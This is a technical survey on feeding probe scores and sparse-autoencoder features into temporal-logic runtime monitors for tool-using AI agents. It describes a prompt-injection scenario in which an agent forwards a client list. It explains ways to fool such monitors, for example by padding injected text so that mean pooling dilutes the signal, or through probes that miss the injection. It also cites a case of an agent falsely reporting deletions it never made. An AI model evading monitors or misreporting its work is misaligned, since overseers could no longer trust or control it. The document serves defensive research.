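# Interpretability signals as atomic propositions in formal runtime monitors for AI agents

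## Runtime monitors, atomic propositions and signals from inside a model

Runtime verification checks a system against a formally stated rule while the system runs. The program that does the checking, called a runtime monitor, receives a description of the run one step at a time and gives a verdict on the rule after each step. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, contrasts this with model checking, which explores every behaviour that a model of the system allows. A monitor checks only the run that takes place, but it does not need a model of the system, so it suits systems whose workings nobody can write down.

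An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to open files, query databases or send email. Each tool returns text that the model processes before it acts again. A run is one complete execution of an agent on one task. It consists of steps, each of which is one tool call and its result. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents. They found that runtime monitoring was the most mature means of enforcement, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons.

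The monitor works on atomic propositions, or atoms, which are basic statements, such as "a message was sent", that it treats as true or false at each step. The sequence of atom values over a run is the trace. Traditionally, the values come straight from a record of events. For agents, some can now come from a trained classifier applied to the model's internal state or written reasoning. The classifier can give an atom the wrong value, and the monitor cannot detect the error.

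### Rules about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with operators about time. Six of them matter here.

| Operator | When it holds at the present step |
|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* holds now and at every later step |
| eventually *p* | *p* holds now or at some later step |
| *p* until *q* | *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that |
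| once *p* | *p* holds now or held at some earlier step |
| historically *p* | *p* holds now and held at every earlier step |
| *p* since *q* | *q* holds now or held at some earlier step, and *p* has held at every step after that, up to now |

This version of "since" comes from Havelund and Roşu's 2002 paper *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, on monitoring programs at NASA. Bollig's lecture notes use a strict "since", which requires *q* to have held at an earlier step and does not depend on the current value of *p*. In a rule about messages sent without approval, the strict operator would not count an approval that arrived in the same step as the message.

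Monitoring past-time operators takes little computation, because each can be worked out by looking one step back. "*p* since *q*" holds now if *q* holds now, or if *p* holds now and "*p* since *q*" held at the previous step. Havelund and Roşu turned such equations into an algorithm that stores the truth values of the rule's parts for only the current and previous steps, so its memory use stays constant however long the run lasts.

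### Why a rule can stay undecided

Future-time operators are harder to monitor because their truth can depend on steps that have not happened yet. If no approval has arrived by step 10, "eventually approved" is still undecided. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore gave the monitor three verdicts. A rule is satisfied if every possible continuation of the steps so far would satisfy it, violated if no continuation would, and undecided otherwise. They argued that two verdicts are misleading because a user needs to know whether a rule has been settled for good or has only not been broken yet.

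Take the rule "not send until approved". One way to monitor it is formula progression: after each step the monitor rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, give the rewriting rule for "until". For atoms it says that "*p* until *q*" becomes

(value of *q* now) or [(value of *p* now) and (*p* until *q*)].

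Here *p* is "not send" and *q* is "approved". Suppose a step contains neither a message nor an approval. The rule becomes "false or (true and the rule)", which simplifies to the rule itself, so the verdict stays undecided. If the next step contains a message and no approval, the rule becomes "false or (false and the rule)", which simplifies to false, so the rule is violated. If that step had contained an approval instead, the first part would have been true and the rule satisfied, whatever the agent sent afterwards.

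Amjad and colleagues proved that progression gives exactly the three-valued verdicts, provided that the simplifier detects every formula that must be true and every formula that cannot be true. A weaker simplifier can delay a verdict. For example, "either *a* holds at the next step or it does not" is true before anything has happened, but a simplifier that treats the two halves separately reaches that verdict one step later.

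Some rules stay undecided however long a monitor watches. One example is "Always, if a request arrives, then eventually an acknowledgement", because after any finite number of steps the run could still go on to satisfy or violate it. A rule that an agent must eventually tell its user about every suspicious email has the same form. Dantas and colleagues define safety over complete, finite plans, which works for auditing a run after it ends. But a monitor that is supposed to stop an action has to decide during the run, when *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) treats the steps so far as the beginning of a longer behaviour, not a completed trace.

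A rule of the form "always not *X*" can be violated at a definite step, but it can never be satisfied while the run might continue. Until the monitor reports a violation, its verdict is therefore "undecided". A violation is final by definition. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found this finality too strict when the atoms are noisy, and added a variant of their monitor that resets after each violation and continues.

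### Where the truth values come from

The labelling function assigns truth values to the atoms. Alamdari and colleagues define it as a function from the history of an agent's inputs and outputs to the set of atoms that hold at the current step. It may use only the latest exchange or the whole history, and it can be almost anything, such as a string match, a unit test, a classifier, a human reviewer or another language model. In their system, TRAC, a language model can do the labelling while progression handles the reasoning about time. With this split, small models used as labellers matched or beat much larger models that judged whole logs by themselves. However, the proof that TRAC's verdicts are sound assumes a perfect labelling function.

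That assumption is fairly safe for logged atoms, which are read directly from a record of events. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind that checks every tool call before it runs, with rules that use "once", "since" and "previous". In one of their cases, a shop's agent picks up an instruction hidden in a tool's output and tries to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card. Without any information from inside the model, the monitor blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the account.

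A log records what an agent did, but not what it was pursuing or what it had noticed, and the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on where the idea came from. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this limitation. They wrote five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" and applied them to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection (the planting of instructions in text that an agent will read). The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the benign runs. In the banking tasks, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%. Because the recordings contained no approvals, the rules in effect flagged certain types of action, including money transfers that were part of benign banking tasks.

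Kekatos and colleagues blame the recordings and propose a richer log with twelve fields. Where such a log can settle the question, it is the better remedy because it is easier to check than a classifier. But strictness based on the log alone can prevent the agent from completing legitimate tasks. On DTap, another benchmark of attacks, Sankar and colleagues cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9% in a deployment that gave the agent no permission to write anything, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A signal for injection could allow a monitor to be strict only in runs where the model has started to follow the wrong text.

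A monitor is also limited by what it can observe, however carefully its rules are written. Bollig distinguishes propositions that an observer can see from hidden ones, and gives the example of a system in which faulty and fault-free runs produce identical observations. No monitor can tell those runs apart without a new observation. A learned signal is an attempt to supply one, though it will sometimes be wrong.

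### Three learned signals

**Probes.** A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called the activation. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from examples with known labels. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score. The score is ready as soon as the chosen layer has processed the token, so a score for text in a tool result can be ready before the model writes its next tool call. Outside users of a closed model cannot access its activations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a workaround in which a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, processes the record of an agent built on Llama-3.3-70B, and the probe uses the small model's activations. Such a probe can detect that injected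 text is present, but this does not show whether the agent followed it.

**Sparse-autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents an activation using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the activation *h* at a token becomes *z* = TopK(σ(*Wh* + *b*)), where the matrix *W* and vector *b* are learned, σ is a simple function applied to each entry, and TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero. A second matrix reconstructs an approximation of *h* from *z*. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and its value is the feature's strength at that token. Training the dictionary requires no labels; researchers describe each feature afterwards, typically from the passages where it is strong. At run time, a feature's value is available as soon as a probe's score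 would be. Probes can also be trained on SAE features, as in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*.

**Chain-of-thought classifiers.** Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A chain-of-thought classifier is a model that labels passages of that text, for instance as "plans to follow an instruction found in an email". It needs no access to activations, but it can label a passage only once it has been written, so its label comes later than a probe's. The label is in time to stop a tool call only if the relevant reasoning comes before the call. Alamdari and colleagues mention this line of work as a possible way to detect misbehaviour that would otherwise stay hidden.

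Earlier work has already put learned signals into logical rules. *GAVEL* (2026) breaks a model's behaviour into "cognitive elements", detects them from activations and combines the detections with logical rules. It leaves better handling of violations that develop over a long stretch to future work. In robotics, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies full temporal rules to learned representations of camera images and other sensor data. One example rule is that a gripper holding an object must not drop it before the object reaches a deposit box.

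### A running example

Consider an office agent with access to a mailbox, and a monitor with three atoms:

- *send*: the agent sends an external message (logged);
- *approved*: the user agrees (logged);
- *inj*: the model treats text in this step's tool result as an instruction (learned).

The full rule is "always not (*send* and (not *approved* since *inj*))". The monitor raises an alarm when the agent is sending something out, it has at some point taken an instruction from a tool result, and the user has not agreed to anything since then.

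We call the "since" part the armed condition. By the one-step-back equation, the monitor is armed if *inj* holds now, or if it was armed at the previous step and *approved* is false now. Tracking this condition therefore takes only one stored bit. In the run below, a user has asked the agent to answer a customer's question and then sort the remaining mail. All labels are correct, and *approved* is false throughout.

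| Step | What happens | *send* | *inj* | Armed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the customer's question | false | false | no | undecided |
| 2 | It emails the answer | true | false | no | undecided |
| 3 | It opens a second email, which contains a planted request to forward the client list, and takes up the request | false | true | yes | undecided |
| 4 | It fetches the client list | false | false | yes | undecided |
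| 5 | It emails the list to an outside address | true | false | yes | violated |

The monitor raises an alarm only at step 5. A rule based on the log alone, "no *send* without an earlier *approved*", would also have fired at step 2, on the reply the user had asked for. Because the monitor is armed from step 3 onwards, it can block the second message before the agent sends it.

If the user had agreed to something at step 4, the monitor would have been disarmed and step 5 would have passed. This is a weakness of the example, since the user might have agreed to something unrelated. Sankar and colleagues fix this by tying each confirmation to one exact proposal and allowing it to be used only once.

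If the probe behind *inj* misses the planted request and every other label stays the same, *inj* is false at step 3 and the monitor is never armed. When *send* becomes true at step 5, the agent sends the client list and the verdict remains undecided. That verdict is correct for the trace the monitor received, which is the same as the trace of an agent that sent two ordinary emails.

If the probe instead fires wrongly at step 1, on the customer's harmless question, it arms the monitor too early, and the monitor raises an alarm at step 2 over a legitimate reply. The monitor would also stay armed until the next approval, so one false positive can hold up every message in between. A wrong *inj* at step 4 would change nothing, because the monitor is already armed by then.

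## Turning a score into a truth value at each step

In the office-agent example, *inj* was either true or false at each step. But a probe gives one score per token, and the tool result in a single step may contain thousands of tokens. Whoever builds the monitor has to decide which tokens belong to a step, how to combine their scores, and how high a score must be to count as true. These decisions don't appear in the rule, but they can change what it forbids.

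### Thresholds and pooling

The usual starting point is to set a threshold, such as 0.5, and count a token as "firing" if its score is above it. A higher threshold gives fewer false firings but more misses. Developers generally choose the threshold by trying values on labelled examples, though some methods attach a statistical guarantee to the choice.

Pooling then turns the token results into one value for the step. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) uses three versions. LAST is true if the final token fires, ANY if at least one token fires, and COUNT2 if at least two do. Another common version averages the scores and compares the mean with a threshold. The table applies all four to invented scores for two very short tool results from the office run, with a threshold of 0.5.

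| Tool result | Token scores | LAST | ANY | COUNT2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's question (step 1) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.0 | false | true | false | 0.20, false |
| Planted request (step 3) | 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | false | true | true | 0.42, false |

Only COUNT2 labels both steps correctly. LAST and the mean miss the planted request, and ANY also fires on the customer's harmless question.

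Lowering the mean's threshold to 0.3 would fix this case. But if the attacker pads the email with twenty harmless tokens that score 0.1 each, its mean falls from 0.42 to 0.16, below the mean for the customer's question. Spanioli and David warn that averaging can dilute a signal that appears early in a text.

Padding a text cannot dilute ANY, but ANY becomes less reliable as texts get longer. Suppose each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of firing wrongly. ANY is then wrongly true for about 5% of harmless 50-token tool results. At 1,000 tokens, ANY is wrongly true about 63% of the time and COUNT2 about 26%. Scores of neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, so real rates will differ, but they will still rise with length. A single threshold will therefore give the same atom very different error rates if an agent receives a one-line confirmation at one step and a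 long web page at the next.

Developers can also train a probe to learn how to pool scores across steps. *D²-Monitor* (2026) studies probes for diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole draft. It compares probes that use the mean, the last refinement step or a majority vote with probes that learn how to weight each step or carry memory between steps. Learned pooling may be more accurate, but it makes it harder to tell which earlier evidence made the atom true.

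### The temporal operator inside the atom

If each token counts as one tick of a finer clock, three of these versions are temporal formulas. Let *f* mean "this token fires".

- LAST is *f* at the present token.
- ANY is "once *f*".
- COUNT2 is "once (*f* and previous (once *f*))", where "previous *p*" means that *p* held one token earlier.

ANY and COUNT2 need as little memory as other past-time formulas. The serving software that Spanioli and David built keeps one bit per feature for ANY and a two-bit counter for COUNT2, and updates both as tokens arrive.

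The mean does not fit this scheme. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that Boolean past-time logic cannot aggregate numbers, so it cannot directly express a bounded false-positive rate over a rolling window. A threshold on a mean has the same problem and needs either a finite encoding or a richer specification language with arithmetic.

Because pooling is part of the logic, it matters where the pooling restarts. Suppose *inj* means "any token so far in the run has fired" instead of "any token in this step's tool result has fired". *inj* is then true at every step from step 3 onwards. The armed condition, "not *approved* since *inj*", holds whenever *inj* holds now, so it never switches off again and approval no longer has any effect. If the user approves a message at step 4, the monitor still raises an alarm when the agent sends it at step 5, even though the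 written rule has not changed.

The versions also differ in when their truth values become final. ANY can become true halfway through a tool result and then stays true until the result ends, so a monitor can react at once. A mean can rise above its threshold and fall back, so its final value is known only at the last token.

### Boolean rules over activations

*GAVEL* is the most developed attempt to write rules over atoms derived from activations. It defines 23 "cognitive elements". Seven are instructions to the user, such as "click" or "send", and seven are topics, such as taxation or payment tools. The other nine describe what the model is doing, for example creating content, building trust, threatening someone or posing as a human.

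For each element, the developers had GPT-4.1 write a set of short example texts, which they call an excitation dataset. They then told the monitored model to think about the element while revising each example, and recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. This worked better than passing the examples through the model. The activations are attention outputs (the information each token gathers from earlier ones) from a band of middle and later layers. A small recurrent network, trained on 300 samples per element, processes these activations in segments of five tokens and gives each element a probability. Thresholds set on held-out dialogues turn the probabilities into bits.

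At each token, the system looks back over a window and marks an element as present if it has fired anywhere in that window. In most of the experiments the window was the whole conversation, so "present" means "once". A rule is a Boolean formula over these marks. The nine published rules are:

| Misuse | Elements that must be present |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content, and (click or provide or personal information) |
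| SQL injection | write an SQL query, and incorrect SQL syntax |
| Delusion | conspiratorial, and (emotional engagement or posing as human or sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content, and LGBTQ+, and (threaten or hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | create content, and electoral politics |
| Racism | create content, and ethnoracial identity, and (threaten or hate speech) |
| Tax scam | threaten, and taxation |
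| Romance scam | emotional engagement, and (any instruction to the user or payment tools), and (build trust or posing as human) |
| E-commerce scam | personal information, and payment tools, and any instruction to the user |

The syntax allows "not", but none of these rules uses it, and none depends on the order of events. The tax-scam rule amounts to "once *threaten* and once *taxation*", so it would fire on a conversation in which the model explains a tax form and, an hour later, writes a threat for the villain of a short story. If the window covers the whole conversation, a rule without "not" stays true once it becomes true, so one wrong firing lasts until the conversation ends.

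The tests used dialogues of 7 to 18 exchanges, which GPT-4.1 wrote and GPT-5 checked. Each category had 150 misuse dialogues, 50 of them reserved for setting thresholds, and 500 benign dialogues on closely related topics. On Mistral-7B, the AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen misuse dialogue scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one) was at least 0.98 in every category. The false-positive rate was 2% for elections and tax scams and rounded to zero for the other seven categories. Splitting a category into elements seems to improve precision. A classifier trained on whole misuse categories instead of elements had nearly as high an AUC, averaging 0.97, but it wrongly flagged 7% of benign dialogues on average and 35% of those related to phishing.

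On existing collections of ordinary conversations, *GAVEL* wrongly flagged 0.8% of DialogueSum and 8.8% of UltraChat, which consists of exchanges between users and an assistant. For an agent that handles everyday requests, the UltraChat figure is a better guide than the near-zero rates. Some of these false alarms may come from the rules rather than the detector. Four of the nine rules include "create content", and a request for a neutral essay about an election meets every condition of the election rule. The rates vary even on constructed dialogues. For e-commerce scams, the paper's comparisons give 0%, 4% and 14%, probably because of different thresholds or training runs.

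The case for using activations rests mainly on a comparison with GPT-4, which judged the text of the same dialogues from written definitions. The two did about equally well on plain misuse. When an attacker diluted the harmful content with benign chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for delusion and to zero for tax scams, while *GAVEL* stayed at 86% or higher in every category. *GAVEL* attributes this to its access to internal states. The pooling probably helps too, since chatter can't erase an element that has already fired. When the attacker instead told the model to avoid detection, GPT-4 did better on tax scams, at 91% compared with 71% for *GAVEL*.

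Speed is not an obstacle. The detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that the model needed for each token.

### Small circuits over SAE features

GateWatch, the system that Spanioli and David presented in November 2026, builds its formulas from data. Its atoms are SAE features of Gemma-2-9B. A feature fires at a token if its activation exceeds a threshold supplied with the SAE, and the system records three bits for every feature: LAST, ANY and COUNT2. With 42 layers and about 16,000 features per layer, this gives about two million candidate bits.

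To choose among them, the system ranks each bit *b* by how differently it behaves in the two classes of labelled examples:

|P(*b* = 1 given a positive label) − P(*b* = 1 given a negative label)|.

The method keeps the top few bits and builds a small circuit from them in one of three ways. "Compile" trains a logistic regression, rounds its weights to whole numbers, converts it into logic gates with chip-design software and then prunes the gates that matter least. "Search" looks directly for short formulas made of "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or". "Train" trains a network of adjustable gates like a neural network, then fixes each gate at its most heavily weighted function. In one illustration, one bit records whether a feature for promotional offers has fired anywhere in the text, and another records whether a feature for personal address fires at the last token. For "Get your free prize",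 the first bit is true and the second is false, and the circuit labels the text as spam.

Across 24 classification tasks, Search circuits with at most five gates reached a mean accuracy of 80.49%, using an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. A standard probe on all of the SAE features at layer 20 reached 81.66%, and the best probe on raw activations reached 83.84%. The 1.17-point difference between the circuits and the SAE probe is within the statistical uncertainty.

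That comparison favors the circuits, because they can use every layer and every token, while the standard probes use only the last token at layer 20. With the same restricted access, the Search circuits reached 74.02% accuracy, 7.64 points below the SAE probe. Adding the other layers raised this to 78.54%, and adding ANY and COUNT2 raised it to 80.49%, the full-access result. Across all the circuits, 61% of the selected features used ANY or COUNT2. The choice of pooling therefore contributes to accuracy, but the extra layers contributed more than twice as much in this experiment.

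Using a logical formula as the classifier loses little accuracy. When Spanioli and David gave the features chosen by Search to logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, accuracy stayed between 80.39% and 80.61%. Information is lost earlier, when scores are converted to bits and most of the bits are dropped. In a task on detecting sadness in tweets, with eight bits per tweet, 95% of the examples had the same bit pattern as an example with the opposite label, and no formula over those bits can separate two such examples. With 128 bits, the share fell to 0.2%, but only 7% of the test examples had a pattern that also occurred in training, so a rule learned from these patterns would mostly be applied to patterns absent from the training data.

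The circuits beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points on 13 tasks where the label depends on which concepts occur in a text, such as spam or sentiment. They trailed it by 5.58 on 11 tasks about relations, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The second result is probably more relevant to the atom *inj*, which concerns how the model relates a piece of text to its own task. All 24 tasks are static benchmarks, and none involves an agent at work.

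Someone who replays a run to audit an alarm may not get exactly the same trace. When Spanioli and David compared the probes in their serving software with a reference implementation, 14 of 7,014 predictions (0.2%) differed, which is consistent with rounding errors close to a threshold.

Both systems produce rules that a person can read, which makes a wrong rule easier to spot. But reading a rule is not enough to tell whether the elements or features in it are labeled correctly.

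### Keeping the margin

A bit does not record how close the decision was. Signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for signals that are real numbers, keeps this information. Instead of true or false, each formula gets a robustness, which is the margin by which it holds or fails:

- for "the score is at least *c*", the robustness is the score minus *c*;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger;
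- "always" takes the smallest value over the steps, and "eventually" and "once" the largest.

A positive result means that the formula holds and a negative one that it fails.

This example reuses the office run, with *inj* based on the mean score and a threshold of 0.5. The scores for steps 1 and 3 come from the earlier table, and the others are invented. Logged atoms are certain, so they get +∞ when true and −∞ when false. Since *approved* is false throughout, "not *approved* since *inj*" reduces to "once *inj*".

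| Step | Mean score | *inj* | *send* | Verdict | Margin of "once *inj*" | Margin of the rule so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | false | false | undecided | −0.30 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0.10 | false | true | undecided | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.42 | false | false | undecided | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.15 | false | false | undecided | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | false | true | undecided | −0.08 | 0.08 |

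At step 5, the value of "*send* and once *inj*" is the smaller of ∞ and −0.08, which is −0.08. "Not" changes the sign, giving 0.08, and "always" keeps the smallest value so far, so the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.08. The Boolean monitor still lets the client list go out. A monitor that tracks the margin could ask the user to confirm any message that would bring it below 0.10.

This lets the operator choose a threshold later and separately for each rule, and sort old runs by how close they came to a violation. The operator still has to choose a threshold, though. With a single learned atom, requiring a margin of 0.10 leads to the same decisions as lowering the probe's threshold from 0.50 to 0.40.

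Because "always" takes a minimum, a run with ten near misses can get the same margin as a run with one. Margins from two probes are comparable only if their scores are on the same scale. A margin is also not a probability, so 0.08 does not mean an 8% chance.

*GAVEL* also uses a numerical score to trace how detection and false positives change with the threshold. For elements joined by "and", the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities. This score can disagree with the rule. Suppose each element has a threshold of 0.5. If two elements both have a probability of 0.55, the rule fires and the score is 0.55. If they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, the rule does not fire, but the score is higher, at 0.63. Robustness avoids this problem because its sign matches the Boolean result whenever it is nonzero.

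Two papers have applied STL to language models, using the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning as the signal. In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025) tested three formulas on Qwen-7B's answers to mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams. The first formula requires that confidence eventually rise above a threshold, the second that it never drop sharply, and the third that it never change sharply in either direction. They used the formula's robustness, with negative values set to zero, as the overall confidence in the answer.

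The main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When the model rated its own confidence, averaging over the steps gave an error of 0.542, and the "eventually" formula reduced this to 0.082. Histogram binning, a standard correction that ignores the order of steps, came close, at 0.095. When confidence came from token probabilities, a smoothed average with no temporal formula had a slightly lower error than the best formula (0.107 against 0.114).

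A monitor has to tell good runs from bad ones, and good calibration alone is not enough for that. The same experiments measured the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). For self-rated confidence, the temporal formulas scored between 0.234 and 0.253, while saying "50%" every time would score 0.25. The formulas corrected the model's overconfidence but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

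In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to find the formulas. The signal is the mean probability of the tokens in each reasoning step. The pooling problem arises here too, because a step full of predictable filler words looks confident. The algorithm combines simple templates, such as "confidence is low at the end", and keeps the formulas that best separate correct from incorrect answers. Formulas for incorrect reasoning transferred between tasks better than formulas for correct reasoning.

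The thresholds inside the formulas were much less stable. Their best values varied strongly from one question to another, while the time windows varied less. A network that set the thresholds separately for each question reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B on CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, from 0.057 to 0.035. If probes behave similarly, one fixed threshold for *inj* may suit some tasks and not others. Separation was again modest. The best setting in a comparison of different numbers of formulas had an AUC of 0.617, where 0.5 is chance. The training also replaces minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, so a margin close to zero can have the wrong sign.

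### The missing combination

As of December 2026, no published system appears to feed probe scores or SAE features into a full temporal-logic monitor for language-model agents, although the parts exist separately.

| System | Where the atoms come from | Logic | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GAVEL* | a detector on activations | "and", "or" and an implicit "once" | whole dialogues |
| GateWatch (Spanioli and David) | SAE features | Boolean circuits over LAST, ANY and COUNT2 | single texts |
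| TRAC (Alamdari and colleagues) | any labelling function, such as a language model | linear temporal logic | logs of inputs and outputs |
| TemporalGuard (described in *SoK*) | the messages in a conversation | past-time temporal logic | conversations |
| STL over confidence (Mao and colleagues) | confidence in each reasoning step | signal temporal logic | finished answers |

The office run shows what the simpler logic cannot do. If *inj* and *send* were elements in *GAVEL*, with the whole run as the window, the rule could be "*inj* and *send*". The agent sends its legitimate reply at step 2 and takes up the planted request at step 3. Both elements are then present, so the rule fires, although the agent has not yet sent anything it should not have. Adding "and not *approved*" makes matters worse, because a single approval at step 1 would switch the rule off for the rest of the run. A shorter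 window would let old approvals expire, but an injection could also expire before the agent acts on it.

GateWatch allows "not", and COUNT2 involves a sequence of two events, but both are firings of the same feature. GateWatch's circuits cannot express that one feature fired after a different one. Each circuit also gives one label to one piece of text, so it could supply the value of *inj* at a step but could not check the rule about *send* and *approved*.

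Connecting a probe to TRAC would take little new logic, because the probe could serve as TRAC's labelling function. Alamdari and colleagues point out that progression lets an operator add or remove a rule without rebuilding the monitor, as long as the atoms exist. The rewritten formula also stays readable, so the system can include it in the agent's prompt as a reminder of what the agent still has to respect.

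Suitable test data are harder to find. *GAVEL* measures success per dialogue, so an element that fires at the wrong moment doesn't lower the score if the dialogue still gets the right label. A "since" rule, however, depends on when each atom becomes true. If the probe detects the planted request of step 3 only at step 6, the armed condition becomes true after the client list has gone out. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to label agent runs step by step and score each atom at the step where the rule uses it.

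## What a probe or feature shows when it fires

Before anyone can label agent runs step by step, they have to decide what would make *inj* true. A high probe score is compatible with at least three definitions. *inj* could mean that the tool result contains a planted instruction (presence), that the model's activations distinguish this instruction from ordinary text (representation), or that the instruction is changing what the model does (action).

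The office rule needs the action claim because it defines *inj* as the model treating text as an instruction. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise a suspicious email and send the summary to the security team. The email contains a planted request, and the activations may well reflect that, but the agent describes the request without following it. A probe that detects the request's presence still arms the monitor, which then blocks the summary.

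### What would count as ground truth

The same three claims apply to another atom a safety team might want, "the model intends to deceive", and each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | *inj* | "The model intends to deceive" |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The tool result contains a planted instruction. | The model's statement is false. |
| Representation | The activations separate instructions from other text of the same length, format and position. | The activations separate true statements from false ones, in honest and deceptive contexts alike. |
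| Action | The agent pursues the planted goal, and does not pursue it when the instruction is absent. | The model makes the statement because it will mislead someone. |

Presence is the easiest thing to label for *inj*, because whoever built the test knows where the planted text is. But a probe can score well on such labels without detecting instructions. In the standard evaluation, the negative examples are other moments from the attacked runs, so they also differ from the positives in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just received. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that such statistics alone reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 across six text agents, mostly because of position in the conversation, while earlier activation probes had reached 0.93 to 0.98. A probe that has learned position would tend to arm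 the monitor late in every run, attacked or not.

A probe that correctly detects planted instructions does not show whether the agent will follow them. According to *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), models may represent a risk, or even state it, and still issue the unsafe tool call. The same internal signal can therefore precede a refusal or an unsafe call. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that a network may not use the information found in it. One way to test whether it does is to alter the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

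To tell from a model's behavior whether it acted on an instruction, an experimenter needs an instruction with visible effects. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) constructs planted text so that executing it, processing it as data and ignoring it lead to different outputs. For example, a line planted in a document to be summarized could ask for a reply in French. A French summary would show that the model followed the line, and an English summary that mentions the line would show that the model processed it as data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) instead records whether the agent goes on to execute the planted goal. This measure is objective, but it misses an agent that tries to follow the instruction but fails, for example because the attacker's address is invalid.

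### Falsehood, lying and intent

A log can sometimes show whether a statement is false in cases of deception. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used up its query quota while cleaning a mailbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A monitor could catch this by comparing the report with the tool-call log. It would need a learned atom only to extract the agent's claim.

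A false statement is not necessarily deceptive. A model that plays a flat-earther in a story states falsehoods without misleading anyone, and an agent can mislead its user with true statements by leaving something out. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes on characters who contradict known facts, points out that some developers present a probe as a deception detector although they effectively trained it to detect lies.

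A probe's training labels may not distinguish truth from the answer the context calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes trained only on contexts that call for a true answer and get one. Labeling those examples by truth or by the prescribed answer gives identical labels, and therefore the same probe. In a deceptive context the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for detecting them add up to one. An AUC of 0.1 for truth, for example, means an AUC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. At the final layer, probes trained only on such compliant contexts detected truth with an AUC near zero, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts reached 1.000, so the activations did contain the information that the original labels had not singled out.

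More varied training data can also repair failures caused by writing style. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models and traced their fragility to narrow training data. Probes trained on a range of styles reached a mean AUC of about 0.98 on styles that were not in their training data. Varied data makes a probe more reliable at detecting whatever its labels mark, which may still not be intent.

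*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) is more optimistic and concludes that probes detect intent rather than patterns in the content, because variation in the training statements explained only 2.5% of the variance in performance. But a probe that detects only whether a statement is false would be just as insensitive to the topic, so this result doesn't separate the two. Stronger evidence would come from changing whether the statement would mislead the user. If a model makes a false statement when the user would believe it, but not when the user already knows the truth, the misleading effect is probably part of the reason for making it. Labelling intent this way requires pairs of runs rather than a single transcript.

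### The information ceiling

Gao gives a short proof that, under certain conditions, activations cannot reveal anything missing from the transcript, although the idea that they can is part of their appeal. Let *O* be the full visible context, *A* the activation, and *Y* what the atom is supposed to track.

1. The model computes *A* from *O*, so *A* = *f*(*O*). For someone who knows *O*, *A* has only one possible value and learning it cannot change the probability of *Y*. In the notation of information theory, *I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0.
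2. Any decision rule *h*(*A*) is also a rule on *O*, namely *h*(*f*(*O*)), so the best rule based on *O* is at least as good as the best rule based on *A*.

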